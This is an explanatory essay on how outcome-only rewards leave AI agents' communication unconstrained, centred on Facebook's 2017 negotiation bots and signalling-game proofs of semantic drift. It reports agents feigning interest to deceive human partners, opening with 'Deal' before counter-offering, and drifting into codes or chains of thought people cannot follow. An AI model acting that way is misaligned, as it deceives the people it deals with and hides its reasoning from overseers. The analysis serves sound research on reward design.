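# Specifying the reward for AI agents: why scoring only the task outcome leaves the form of communication open

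## What a reward scores and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Textbooks teach the method with control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Developers also use it to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, whose actions are words.

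The people who set up an agent's training choose the scoring rule, which covers only part of what the agent does. When an agent has to communicate to succeed, the rule usually measures only the success, so the communication can change during training without lowering the score. Facebook's negotiation bots drifted out of ordinary English in 2017 under this kind of reward, and the same could happen to models that reason in text before they answer.

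### Two agents and a deal

For example, two agents might have to divide six apples and four pears. Each has a private list of what an apple and a pear are worth to it. They exchange typed messages until one accepts a split the other has proposed. The training program then calculates the value of each agent's share from that agent's own list and gives the agent that number as its reward, or zero if they reach no deal. One negotiation, from the first message to the reward, is called an episode.

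An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), the state is the text so far and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. After "I would like the", a policy might give "pears" a probability of 0.5, "apples" 0.3, and the rest of its vocabulary, which often exceeds 50,000 tokens, a combined 0.2. The agent writes by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text, and drawing again. Even strings that no English speaker would write have some probability, though it is usually very small.

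### How the score changes the words

The standard training procedure, the policy gradient, works on a batch of episodes at a time. The program lets the agents negotiate several times and averages the rewards from these episodes. It then makes every word that an agent wrote in an above-average episode slightly more likely in the same context, and every word from a below-average episode slightly less likely. Suppose one agent receives rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 1 in four episodes. The average is 5, so the program weights the words of the first episode by +3, those of the second by +1, those of the third by 0, and those of the fourth by −4.

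For a single episode the update is

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(wₜ | text before wₜ)

where R is the reward, b the average (known as the baseline), π the policy and wₜ the t-th word. The term ∇ log π gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the word becomes more likely. The bracket, or advantage, sets how far to move and whether to move towards the word or away from it.

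The formula is short because most of what shapes an episode drops out of it. Lambert derives it by writing the log-probability of a whole episode as a sum of three parts: the starting situation, the policy's choices, and the responses of the surroundings. Only the policy's choices depend on the parameters, so only they contribute a gradient. In the negotiation, the surroundings include the other agent. The procedure therefore needs only the words and the payment, not an account of what a message meant to the partner or why the partner gave way.

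As a result, everything the agent writes in an episode gets the same credit. If it greets its partner, makes a shrewd offer, misspells "pears" and ends up with a payment of 8, all three get +3. Over many episodes the misspelling will appear in both good and bad deals, and if it doesn't affect the deal, the updates for and against it tend to cancel, though never exactly in a finite run. Some algorithms train a second network to predict the reward from each point in the text, which lets them give different words different credit. That network still learns to predict the same payment, so qualities of the text that don't affect the payment still get no credit.

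### Why an agent that starts in English need not stay there

In the older control problems, an agent starts from random behaviour, but a language model has already been through long training. During pretraining, its developers adjust it to predict each token in a vast body of text, mostly written by people, from the tokens before it. This stage involves no task or reward. The model learns to give high probability to what people tend to write, so two agents built from a model of English text will start their first negotiation in English.

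By the time an agent is trained on reward, pretraining is over, and the updates no longer include the objective of matching human text. The agent's English comes only from its initial parameters, and every update changes the parameters. If an odd phrase happens to occur in a high-reward episode, it becomes more likely, so later episodes contain it more often and later updates build on that change. If the partner is also learning, it can adapt to the phrase instead of being confused by it. This movement of an agent's messages away from human language is called language drift.

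Lambert treats drift from the original model as a general risk of applying reinforcement learning to a model that is already capable. The common safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the word probabilities of the model being trained move from those of a frozen earlier copy. He adds that many developers who train models to reason now turn this penalty off.

### Scoring the outcome or scoring the steps

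The payment for the fruit is an outcome-only reward: the program computes it from the final split, whatever the agents wrote on the way. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, use a strict version of the definition for text, in which the reward depends on the episode only through its last token. A process reward scores the intermediate steps as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

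R(outcome) = 1 if the final answer passes the check, otherwise 0

R(process) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here rₜ is the score for step t, given the steps before it. In the negotiation, rₜ could be the score for each message, based for instance on whether its claims are true.

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that an outcome reward is a special case of a process reward, with all the intermediate scores set to zero. On that view, the fruit reward gives every message a score of zero, whether the message is a clear offer or gibberish.

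Designers have good reasons to score only the outcome. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods for agents, cites low cost and high reliability: a final answer usually meets a clear standard or fails it, while judgements about steps tend to be subjective and inconsistent. The drawback is that the agent has to learn everything from one number at the end. Process rewards give denser feedback, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* they are harder to collect, and easier to exploit when badly specified.

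Scoring each step of a solution may also leave the wording as open as scoring only the outcome does. The process reward models that Lambert describes learn to label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a step can be correct without being readable. He also describes outcome reward models, which output a score at every token but learn those scores from the final answer alone. Anyone judging a reward therefore has to check which facts its scores depend on, because the frequency of the scores doesn't show this.

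### Answers that a program can check

Outcomes in mathematics and programming are especially easy to score because a program can check the answer. Training on such scores is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) compares it with two other ways of training a model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, and preference tuning uses a learned judge to teach taste. With verifiable rewards, the judge is a program, such as an exact-match check or a unit test (a small script that runs code on known inputs). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, factual questions and games as other domains where such checks are available.

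In one of Lambert's examples, a model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It lists the primes, adds them one at a time and puts 77 in a box. A short script compares the boxed number with the correct answer and gives a reward of 1. The reward would be the same if the model showed no working, or if its working contained two mistakes that cancelled out. For code, the script runs the model's function on known inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is right, though some developers make the reward proportional to the number of tests passed.

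The text before the boxed answer is a chain of thought, which a model writes as it works towards an answer. The term originally referred to what language models wrote when prompted to think step by step. Models trained heavily on checkable answers now write such text before they reply, and it can run to thousands of tokens on hard problems.

A chain of thought relates to the boxed answer roughly as the messages in the negotiation relate to the deal. In the negotiation, one agent, the speaker, writes a message and another, the listener, acts on it. With a chain of thought, a single model fills both roles, since it chooses each token based on the text it has already written. In both cases the score comes from the result, but the text can affect that result, so training for a higher score can change the text.

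A model can reach a correct answer, and pass a valid check, through a chain of thought that nobody can follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that a checkable reward has only one failure mode, a solution that passes the check without being correct. That claim is fair for answers, but incomplete if the designer also cares about the chain of thought.

### A tie and a wrong ranking

When a reward omits something the designer cares about, two different failures can follow, and they are often conflated. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguished them early. In the first, an objective focuses on one task and ignores the rest of the environment, and so "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. In the second, called reward hacking, the objective has a clever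 solution that scores high but defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

In the negotiation, an indifferent reward looks like this. The last column is what the designer would award after reading the whole dialogue.

| Behaviour | Reward | Designer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| English messages, deal worth 7 | 7 | 10 |
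| Private code, deal worth 7 | 7 | 4 |

Because these two behaviours earn equal rewards, they have equal advantages, and the policy gradient favours neither on average. Which one the agent learns depends on something else, perhaps the effects of pretraining, chance, or a side effect of the training method. The agent may well keep using English, but the reward wouldn't be the reason. A reward based only on the deal is the same for ordinary English and for English with its words consistently swapped, provided the listener swaps them too.

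Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that very different behaviours can earn almost the same reward. In their task, a model must follow a chain of links to its end, and the reward checks only the end point. With one set of parameters, the model goes straight along the chain, while with another it steps backwards most of the time and can wander for arbitrarily long before it arrives. Both can come arbitrarily close to the maximum reward. They also prove, for a very simple model, that training settles on the direct route if the training data contain enough easy examples. In that case, the data and the training dynamics determine which of the equally rewarded behaviours the model learns.

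The second failure needs a pair of behaviours on which the reward and the designer disagree outright:

| Behaviour | Reward | Designer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is truthful about what it wants, deal worth 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent misstates what it wants, deal worth 8 | 8 | 2 |

The reward itself now favours the misstatement. Whenever a batch contains both behaviours, the misstatement has the higher advantage, so better optimisation makes it more likely.

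Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this distinction in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy, the measurable score used in training, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom gives 2 both to a robot that cleans all three rooms and to one that leaves the kitchen dirty, while the true rewards are 3 and 2. This proxy is unhackable because it produces ties but no reversals. A proxy that counts only the attic gives 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning just the other two rooms, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. This reverses the order, so the proxy is hackable.

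A proxy reward is unhackable if a rise in the proxy score never comes with a fall in the true score. This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the true score can still fall while the proxy score stays level, as an indifferent reward allows. For example, a reward that gives everything the same score is unhackable.

Ties are also easy to break. If the private code prevents a few misunderstandings and brings in deals worth 7.1, the reward ranks it above English, and the first failure becomes the second. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two is constant. Whether a reward is indifferent or perverse therefore depends on which two behaviours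 are compared and what each earns. The difference in earnings also determines how large the correction must be. Any bonus for English breaks the tie at 7, but if the code earns 7.1 the bonus must exceed 0.1, and the penalty for the misstatement about the fruit must exceed 2.

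## The Facebook negotiation bots of 2017

In June 2017 Facebook's AI research lab published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an experiment in which programs learned to negotiate in English. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, and they chose a task in which success is easy to score. In some early runs, two agents learned from each other and stopped using normal English. The agents in the published results kept to English but developed other habits that nobody had designed.

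### Books, hats and balls

The task works like the fruit negotiation described earlier, but with five to seven books, hats and balls instead of apples and pears. Each agent's private values add up to 10 over the whole collection. Every item is worth something to at least one agent, and some are worth something to both, so the agents can't both score 10 and have to bargain.

In one of the published dialogues, a human and an agent divide one book, one hat and three balls. The human values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and each ball at 0. They agree that the agent gets the book and hat and the human gets the balls, so the agent scores 10 points and the human scores 6.

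The talk ends when one side signals that they have a deal. Each side then separately states the agreed split. If the statements match, each side scores the value of its own share. If they conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, the two sides may also end the talk without a deal, in which case both score zero.

The messages can affect the score by influencing who gets what and by determining whether both sides understand the split the same way. A message therefore has to have the right effect on the partner, but it doesn't have to be in English. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that in the early experiments "we only reward them for achieving their goal, not for using good English".

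### Imitation first, then reward

The agents' English came from 5,808 dialogues between people, which the researchers collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers $0.15 per dialogue, with a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. The workers reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average.

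The model was a small recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Unlike today's language models, it was not pretrained on other text, so its only examples of English came from people bargaining over books, hats and balls.

In the first stage of training, the model learned by imitation to predict the next word from the items, one side's values and the dialogue so far, and to predict the final split at the end. The resulting model wrote fluent sentences but negotiated poorly. Slides for *Deal of No Deal?* [sic], a talk by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, show one side demanding everything and the model replying, "Sounds good to me!"

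The second stage used the policy gradient, with a running average of past scores as the baseline. Instead of giving every word in an episode the same credit, Lewis and colleagues gave more to words near the end:

change in parameters ∝ Σₜ 0.95^(T−t) × (r − μ) × ∇ log π(wₜ | text before wₜ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ the running average, T the length of the dialogue and t the position of the word. The last word gets full credit, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 36% of it. The discount depends only on a word's position, so it doesn't favour good English either.

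The natural way to run this stage is to let both agents learn. Lewis and colleagues tried this and reported the result in one sentence, saying that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". In its announcement of the work, Facebook added only that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating".

The researchers then let only one agent learn and froze its partner as a copy of the imitation model, so the learner's messages had to work on a partner that still responded to them as English. They also made one supervised update after every four reward updates, using a batch of 16 examples from the human dialogues. These supervised updates added a training objective for language, separate from the reward, that pulled the learner's word probabilities back towards human ones. The reward for a negotiation was still the value of the deal, so Lewis was speaking loosely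 when he told Snopes that the bots were rewarded for correct English.

### Higher scores, fewer deals with people

The published agents trained on 4,086 simulated negotiations. The researchers also tested dialogue rollouts, a planning method that doesn't change the model's parameters. Before each turn, the program draws ten candidate messages from the model, simulates five continuations of each to the end of the negotiation, and sends the candidate with the best average result. This method can run on either the imitation model or the reward-trained one.

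Lewis and colleagues tested all four combinations on new scenarios, against the imitation model and against people who had been told their partners were human. The table below lists the agent's average points first and its partner's second. Talks without a deal count as zero.

| Agent | Points against the imitation model | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
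| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training clearly worked when the agent negotiated with the partner it had trained with. The results against people were more mixed, although the paper's summary is that goal-based methods beat imitation there too. The summary holds for the margin between the agent's score and the person's. The imitation model finished 1.1 points behind the people it faced, while the agent with reward training and look-ahead finished 0.4 ahead. But the reward was based on an agent's own points, not its lead. By that measure, both reward-trained agents did slightly worse against people than plain imitation, and only imitation with look-ahead did better.

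The missing points were lost in talks that ended without a deal. The agent with reward training and look-ahead averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but it reached one in only 57.2% of its talks. Lewis and colleagues found that their goal-based agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. This worked on the imitation model, which gives way easily, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. In one dialogue from their slides, the agent says four times that it will take the balls and the hat, while the person asks whether it is reading the messages and then ends the talk.

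The researchers also measured how far the language had moved, mainly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On messages written by people, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reward-trained model 5.86, about 7% higher.

Lewis and colleagues caution that this needn't mean worse English, since it "may also indicate different strategic decisions about what to say". An agent that has learned to refuse poor offers will assign a lower probability to "ok, deal" even if its grammar is perfect.

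A second measure in the paper supports them. The researchers had each system rank whole human messages among 2,083 candidates, where a lower average rank means the system is more human-like. Reward training barely changed the average, from 521.8 to 517.6, but adding look-ahead to the imitation model raised it to 844.1. Look-ahead leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged and favours messages that are likely to earn more points, so the increase probably reflects strategy and not broken grammar.

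Both measures use text that people wrote, so they indicate how well a model anticipates human bargainers but give only indirect evidence about whether a person could follow the model's own messages. Better evidence comes from the agents' conversations with people, most of whom, according to Facebook, didn't realise they were talking to a bot.

### Feigned interest and false agreement

Some of the agents' new habits produced grammatical English. In one dialogue, an agent and a human divide four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent values only the hats, at 5 points each. It first asks for everything except the ball, and the human refuses. It then says that it needs the hats and that the human can have the rest, and the human accepts. The agent appears to compromise by giving up books that were worthless to it, but it scores the maximum of 10 points, while the human gets 6.

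Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this kind and conclude that the agents learned to deceive. People in the dataset were generally honest, so after the imitation stage of training, the model gives a misleading message a low probability. But a method that chooses messages for their expected points will still pick a misleading one if it tends to win a better split.

However, the paper doesn't report how many of these cases there were or test whether the agents tried to manipulate their partners' beliefs. An agent that simply opens with a large demand and then retreats to what it needs would produce the same dialogue. The slides are more careful and call the models "apparently deliberately deceptive".

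It is also unclear whether the bots' feigned interest counts as a fault. Reward hacking requires behaviour that the designer would rate as worse, but the designers seem to have been pleased. In its announcement, Facebook listed feigned interest under "intelligent maneuvers" and noted that people use the tactic regularly. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, co-author Dhruv Batra says with evident delight that no human had programmed it. A customer negotiating with such a bot might rate it differently, and Quartz suggested at the time that an English-speaking bot that had learned to lie was perhaps the more worrying result.

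The agent with reward training and look-ahead also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this habit came from a pattern in the human dialogues, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end and the other side rarely goes on bargaining afterwards. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that an offer is more likely to be accepted if it begins with "I agree".

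This is an example of semantic drift, in which the text stays fluent but its words lose their usual meaning. "Deal" no longer signalled acceptance; it was used to discourage a reply. Neither remedy prevents this. The frozen partner learned from the same human dialogues, so it is likely to respond to "I agree" in the way that helps the agent. The supervised updates keep "I agree" likely as an opening, but a few updates on human text only weakly constrain what the agent says next.

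### Where the transcript came from

The project became famous for an exchange that doesn't appear in the paper. One bot repeats variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops, and the other answers "balls have a ball to me to me to me" and continues in the same way. This is structural drift, in which the text stops being grammatical.

The earliest dated page with the exchange is The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), from 19 June, five days after Facebook's announcement. It prints twelve lines under the names Bob and Alice, but the site edited the page later, so the transcript may not have been there on the first day. Adrienne LaFrance published the same twelve lines in *The Atlantic* on 20 June, according to Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a post by the linguist Mark Liberman from the same day. Her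 article, which survives in full as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), presents the exchange as one Facebook had observed and quotes a spokesperson for the lab.

Lewis and colleagues' slides include the opening lines of the exchange, without the names, as a product of goal-based training, which confirms that the text came from the experiment. The slides are undated, so they don't establish who published the lines first. Another slide gives an example of a failure in good English, in which two agents keep demanding the same hats from each other. The remedies come immediately afterward and consist of keeping one model fixed and interleaving supervised updates.

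On 14 July the magazine *Fast Co. Design* quoted Batra as saying that "there was no reward to sticking to English language", in a passage that Snopes reproduces. He then posted about it on Facebook, on 31 July according to the fact-checking site BOOM, or late on 1 August according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). He wrote that agents trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward", and that the study of agents that invent languages was an established field, with publications going back decades.

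### The shutdown story

By the time Batra posted, much of the press was reporting that Facebook had shut its bots down in alarm. BOOM traced how the story grew. The *Fast Co. Design* article had said that Facebook chose to make its bots speak plain English. On 29 July the website Inquisitr published a more dramatic story about the garbled lines, and Tech Times followed the next day. The Indian news agency IANS then distributed the story to many newspapers. IANS also linked the supposed shutdown to a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg over the dangers of AI, and got the order of events wrong.

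Gizmodo collected headlines including one that said Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and another that asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) recounts that the *Mirror*, the *Sun*, the *Independent* and the *Telegraph* all ran alarming versions of the story in Britain on 1 August.

"There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, and some runs had produced bots that couldn't, so it stopped those runs and changed the training. Batra likewise wrote in his post that if this counted as shutting down an AI, researchers would be doing it every time they stopped a job on a machine. The dates support their account. The paper and the mid-June announcement already describe the frozen partner and the supervised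 updates, so the researchers had dealt with the drift at least six weeks before the headlines appeared.

Several corrections introduced smaller errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rightly mocked the panic but attributed the gibberish to a software bug that the researchers found and fixed. Neither Lewis nor Batra described a bug. The program computed its reward as intended, but the researchers had chosen a reward that did not cover how the bots communicated. *Fast Co. Design* called the system a "generative adversarial network", in which one network learns to produce data and another learns to spot the fakes, but the bots learned by policy gradient.

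Other outlets corrected the story within days. The *Independent* itself published a follow-up on 3 August, *Facebook's artificial intelligence agents creating their own language is more normal*, in which Griffin (2017) explained that the researchers had changed the rules of the experiment rather than shut it down.

The Facebook story resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on a social network called Moltbook appeared to discuss private channels away from human readers. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, asked Batra about the resemblance and argued that the causes were almost certainly different. The Facebook bots' language drifted while training on a reward was still changing their parameters. The models on Moltbook had finished training and were probably imitating the science fiction and forum posts they had learned from. Batra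 noted that their training data no doubt included the coverage of his experiment.

### What the garbled messages meant

Published translations of the bots' messages differ. According to Kahn, "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", although oranges weren't among the items in the experiment. Neither gives a source. Batra's example, in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item, shows how such a code could work but isn't a translation of these messages.

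The best evidence that the messages affected the negotiations comes from LaFrance's article, in which the lab's spokesperson said that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful negotiations, but didn't say how often. Even a high success rate would be inconclusive, because two bots that had both learned to default to the same split could agree on it whatever they wrote. Lewis thought the bots had a simple language "in some sense". Liberman, in Language Log, judged that there wasn't enough information to say whether it resembled a human language.

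Many accounts explain the drift by efficiency, but the transcript is weak support for that, even if it holds for other experiments. Kahn writes that the private language was the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate, and Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that agents with a narrow task often do better with something like Morse code. Yet the line that begins "balls have zero to me" has 20 words, while people doing the same task averaged 7.6 words a turn.

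Batra's two explanations also point to different faults in the reward. If there was no reward for staying in English, the reward favoured neither English nor gibberish, but if gibberish was an unintuitive way to maximise reward, it earned more than English did. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the scores of pairs of bots that had drifted into gibberish with those of pairs that still used English. Lewis and colleagues published no such comparison.

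The researchers published no measurements of the two-sided runs, including how many drifted, how soon, or how the scores changed. The rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 comes from an agent trained with both remedies, so it doesn't measure the drift in the transcript. They also didn't report a run with only one remedy, which would have shown whether the frozen partner or the supervised updates did more to limit the drift. The model had learned its English from a few thousand short dialogues, so how quickly it lost that English is a poor guide to how quickly a model with extensive pretraining would drift.

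## Testing whether a reward can tell two messages apart

Batra knew how the program computed the scores of Facebook's bots, so he could say that they had no reward for sticking to English. Anyone who can read a scoring rule can make the same check before training starts by writing two short episodes by hand and doing a little arithmetic.

### The paired-episode test

The designer begins by listing the properties of the messages that matter, such as being in English, being true or being easy to follow. Each property then gets its own test:

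1. Write an episode that has the property, from the first message to the final result.
2. Copy the episode and rewrite its messages so that they lack the property. Change nothing else, and keep the same result.
3. Apply the scoring rule to both episodes and compare the rewards.

If both episodes earn the same reward, the reward function doesn't distinguish between them. If the good episode earns more, the difference is how much reward the agents would lose by dropping the property. If the bad episode earns more, the reward function ranks them in the wrong order.

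Keeping the result the same assumes that the listener handles the new messages as well as the old ones. That is reasonable when both agents are learning, since each can adapt to the other. But some properties matter because they change the result, and the designer should score the pair again for these, using the result that the new messages would probably produce. In the fruit negotiation, a truthful dialogue and an untruthful one both score 6 if each ends in a deal worth 6, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. If the lie wins the deal worth 8 from the earlier example, the untruthful dialogue scores higher.

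A tie on one pair of messages doesn't prove that the reward ignores the property that differs between them. A rule that deducts a point for messages of more than 100 words gives the same score to messages of 20 and 40 words, even though it depends on length. To show that the reward always ignores a property, the designer has to check whether the property appears anywhere in the formula.

### A negotiation, a translation and a sum

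Facebook's dialogue about one book, one hat and three balls ended with 10 points for the agent and 6 for the human. Suppose two bots reach the same split, but with every message replaced by a line such as "balls have zero to me to me". They still earn 10 and 6, because the reward doesn't depend on the English of the messages. It does depend on the form of the final statements, since a bot that garbled its statement would lose the deal.

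Some translation systems work through an intermediate language. For example, one model might translate French into English and another translate that English into German, with a reward that depends only on how closely the German matches a human translation. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, list this kind of translation among the settings where researchers have had to counter semantic drift.

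To test whether the reward keeps the English faithful to the French, we can compare two episodes that start from the same French sentence about a cat asleep on a chair. In one, the English is "The cat is asleep on the chair". In the other, it is "The dog is asleep on the table", and the second model has learned to translate "dog" as *Katze* and "table" as *Stuhl*. The German is identical in both episodes, so the reward is too. Both English sentences are fluent, so someone who read only the English could not notice the error.

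The test can also reveal a wrong ranking here. French and German each have a familiar and a formal word for "you", while English has one word for both. If the French-to-English model wrote "you you" for the formal word, the English-to-German model could choose the right German word more often. The broken English would then get a higher reward than the correct English because it preserves the distinction between formal and familiar.

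In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, a boxed 77 earns 1 whether the working is right, wrong or missing. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions from complexity theory, that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can't get close to full reward on their chain-following task if it must answer at once, or if it is limited to a fixed number of intermediate steps and the chains are long enough. If it can write as many steps as it needs, it can get arbitrarily close to full reward. Training for the reward can therefore favour writing something down, even though a lucky guess would earn the same reward, but this doesn't imply that what the model writes must be readable.

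### Swapping the labels

Jacob and colleagues study the question in a very small signalling game. A speaker sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". A listener, who can't see the shape, reads the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both agents earn 1 if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

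If each agent sticks to one rule, there are four combinations:

| | Listener follows the English | Listener does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker follows the English | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker says the opposite | 0 | 1 |

The agents earn full reward whenever their rules match each other, whether or not either rule matches the dictionary.

The same holds for any number of observations, messages and actions, provided the reward depends only on the observation o and the action a. Write p(o) for the probability of an observation, I(m | o) for the speaker's probability of sending message m, and E(a | m) for the listener's probability of taking action a. The expected reward, summed over every o, m and a, is

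J(I, E) = Σ p(o) × I(m | o) × E(a | m) × R(o, a)

Now let σ be any relabelling of the messages, meaning a rule that replaces each message with another so that no two end up the same. Give the speaker and the listener the same relabelling:

I′(σ(m) | o) = I(m | o)

E′(a | σ(m)) = E(a | m)

The new speaker sends σ(m) wherever the old one sent m, and the new listener responds to σ(m) as the old one responded to m. Their expected reward is

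J(I′, E′) = Σ p(o) × I′(σ(m) | o) × E′(a | σ(m)) × R(o, a) = J(I, E)

Summing over σ(m) instead of m only changes the order of the messages. The two middle factors equal the old ones by definition, and R(o, a) stays the same because it doesn't contain the message. If the reward were R(o, m, a), the new sum would contain R(o, σ(m), a), which could be larger or smaller than R(o, m, a). So for the reward itself to break the tie, a designer has to make it depend on the message.

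There are n! ways to relabel n messages, which gives 2 for two messages, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. If every message has a different use, each relabelling produces a different code, and agents get the same reward with any of these codes as with English. Jacob and colleagues also trained agents on a strategy game with a fixed list of 500 instructions, for which the number of relabellings has 1,135 digits. The proof holds for imperfect codes too, so agents using half-learned English would get exactly the same reward if its labels were swapped.

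The relabelling applies only to messages between the two agents. In the translation example, the French text and the human German translation keep their usual meanings. The boxed number in the maths example does too, because the checking script can't adapt to a model that writes 78 for 77.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) states the result for cooperative games with many steps, in which each agent sees only part of the situation. If both agents adopt a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged, their expected reward also stays the same. In the paper's example, two players win a point by choosing the same lever out of ten. Strangers who choose at random score 0.1 on average. The researchers then lowered the reward for one lever to 0.9 and trained agents in pairs. Each pair learned to score 1.0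 by settling on one of the other nine levers, but agents from different pairs failed to coordinate. An English speaker dealing with agents that share a private code is likewise a partner from outside the pair.

### How training can reverse a meaning

The relabelling proof shows that English and reversed English earn the same reward, but not which one the agents will learn. For the game with two messages, Jacob and colleagues answer this as well. They give each agent a single parameter. S is the probability that the speaker sends the message that is correct in English, and L is the probability that the listener does what the message means in English. The expected reward is

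S × L + (1 − S) × (1 − L)

The left-hand product is the chance that both follow English, and the right-hand one is the chance that both reverse it. If training adjusts both parameters in very small steps in whichever direction raises the reward, they change at these rates:

dS/dt = L − ½

dL/dt = S − ½

These equations are from the paper and use half the expected reward, which only changes the unit of time. Each agent moves towards English when its partner follows English more than half the time, and away from it when its partner follows it less often.

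Adding the equations shows that S + L − 1 grows in proportion to eᵗ, so it keeps its initial sign. Subtracting them shows that S − L shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. The two parameters therefore both end at 1 if their starting values sum to more than 1, and at 0 if they sum to less than 1. Proposition 1 of the paper covers the second case, in which the agents undergo semantic drift and the listener ends with the meanings reversed.

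Suppose the listener starts at 0.6, so it has some grasp of English, and the speaker at 0.3. The sum is 0.9. Solving the equations for the listener gives

L = ½ − 0.05eᵗ + 0.15e⁻ᵗ

which falls to one half when e²ᵗ = 3, or t = ½ ln 3, about 0.55. With the same listener and a speaker that starts at 0.45, the sum is 1.05. The table follows both pairs.

| Time | Speaker, from 0.30 | Listener | Expected reward | Speaker, from 0.45 | Listener | Expected reward |
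|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The speaker that starts at 0.30 moves towards English at first, because the listener still mostly follows English. But the listener moves away faster and falls below one half when the speaker has reached only 0.33. From then on, each pulls the other further from English. The speaker that starts at 0.45 reaches one half before the listener has fallen far, and the pair keeps the English meanings.

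In both runs the expected reward rises the whole time and ends at 1. A developer who watched only the reward would see two successful runs, and the run that reversed the meanings would look slightly faster.

The proposition is of limited help in explaining Facebook's bots, because a listener that starts above one half can end up reversed only if the speaker starts below one half, already saying the wrong thing more often than not. Facebook's bots had both learned to imitate people, so both presumably started well on the English side, where this model predicts no reversal. The result fits better when developers have taught only the listener what the messages mean, which is how systems of this kind usually get their knowledge of English, according to Jacob and colleagues. Even then, a speaker that starts out choosing at random has S = 0.5, which is enough to preserve English in this game. With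 hundreds of messages, though, a random start could easily put some of them on the wrong side.

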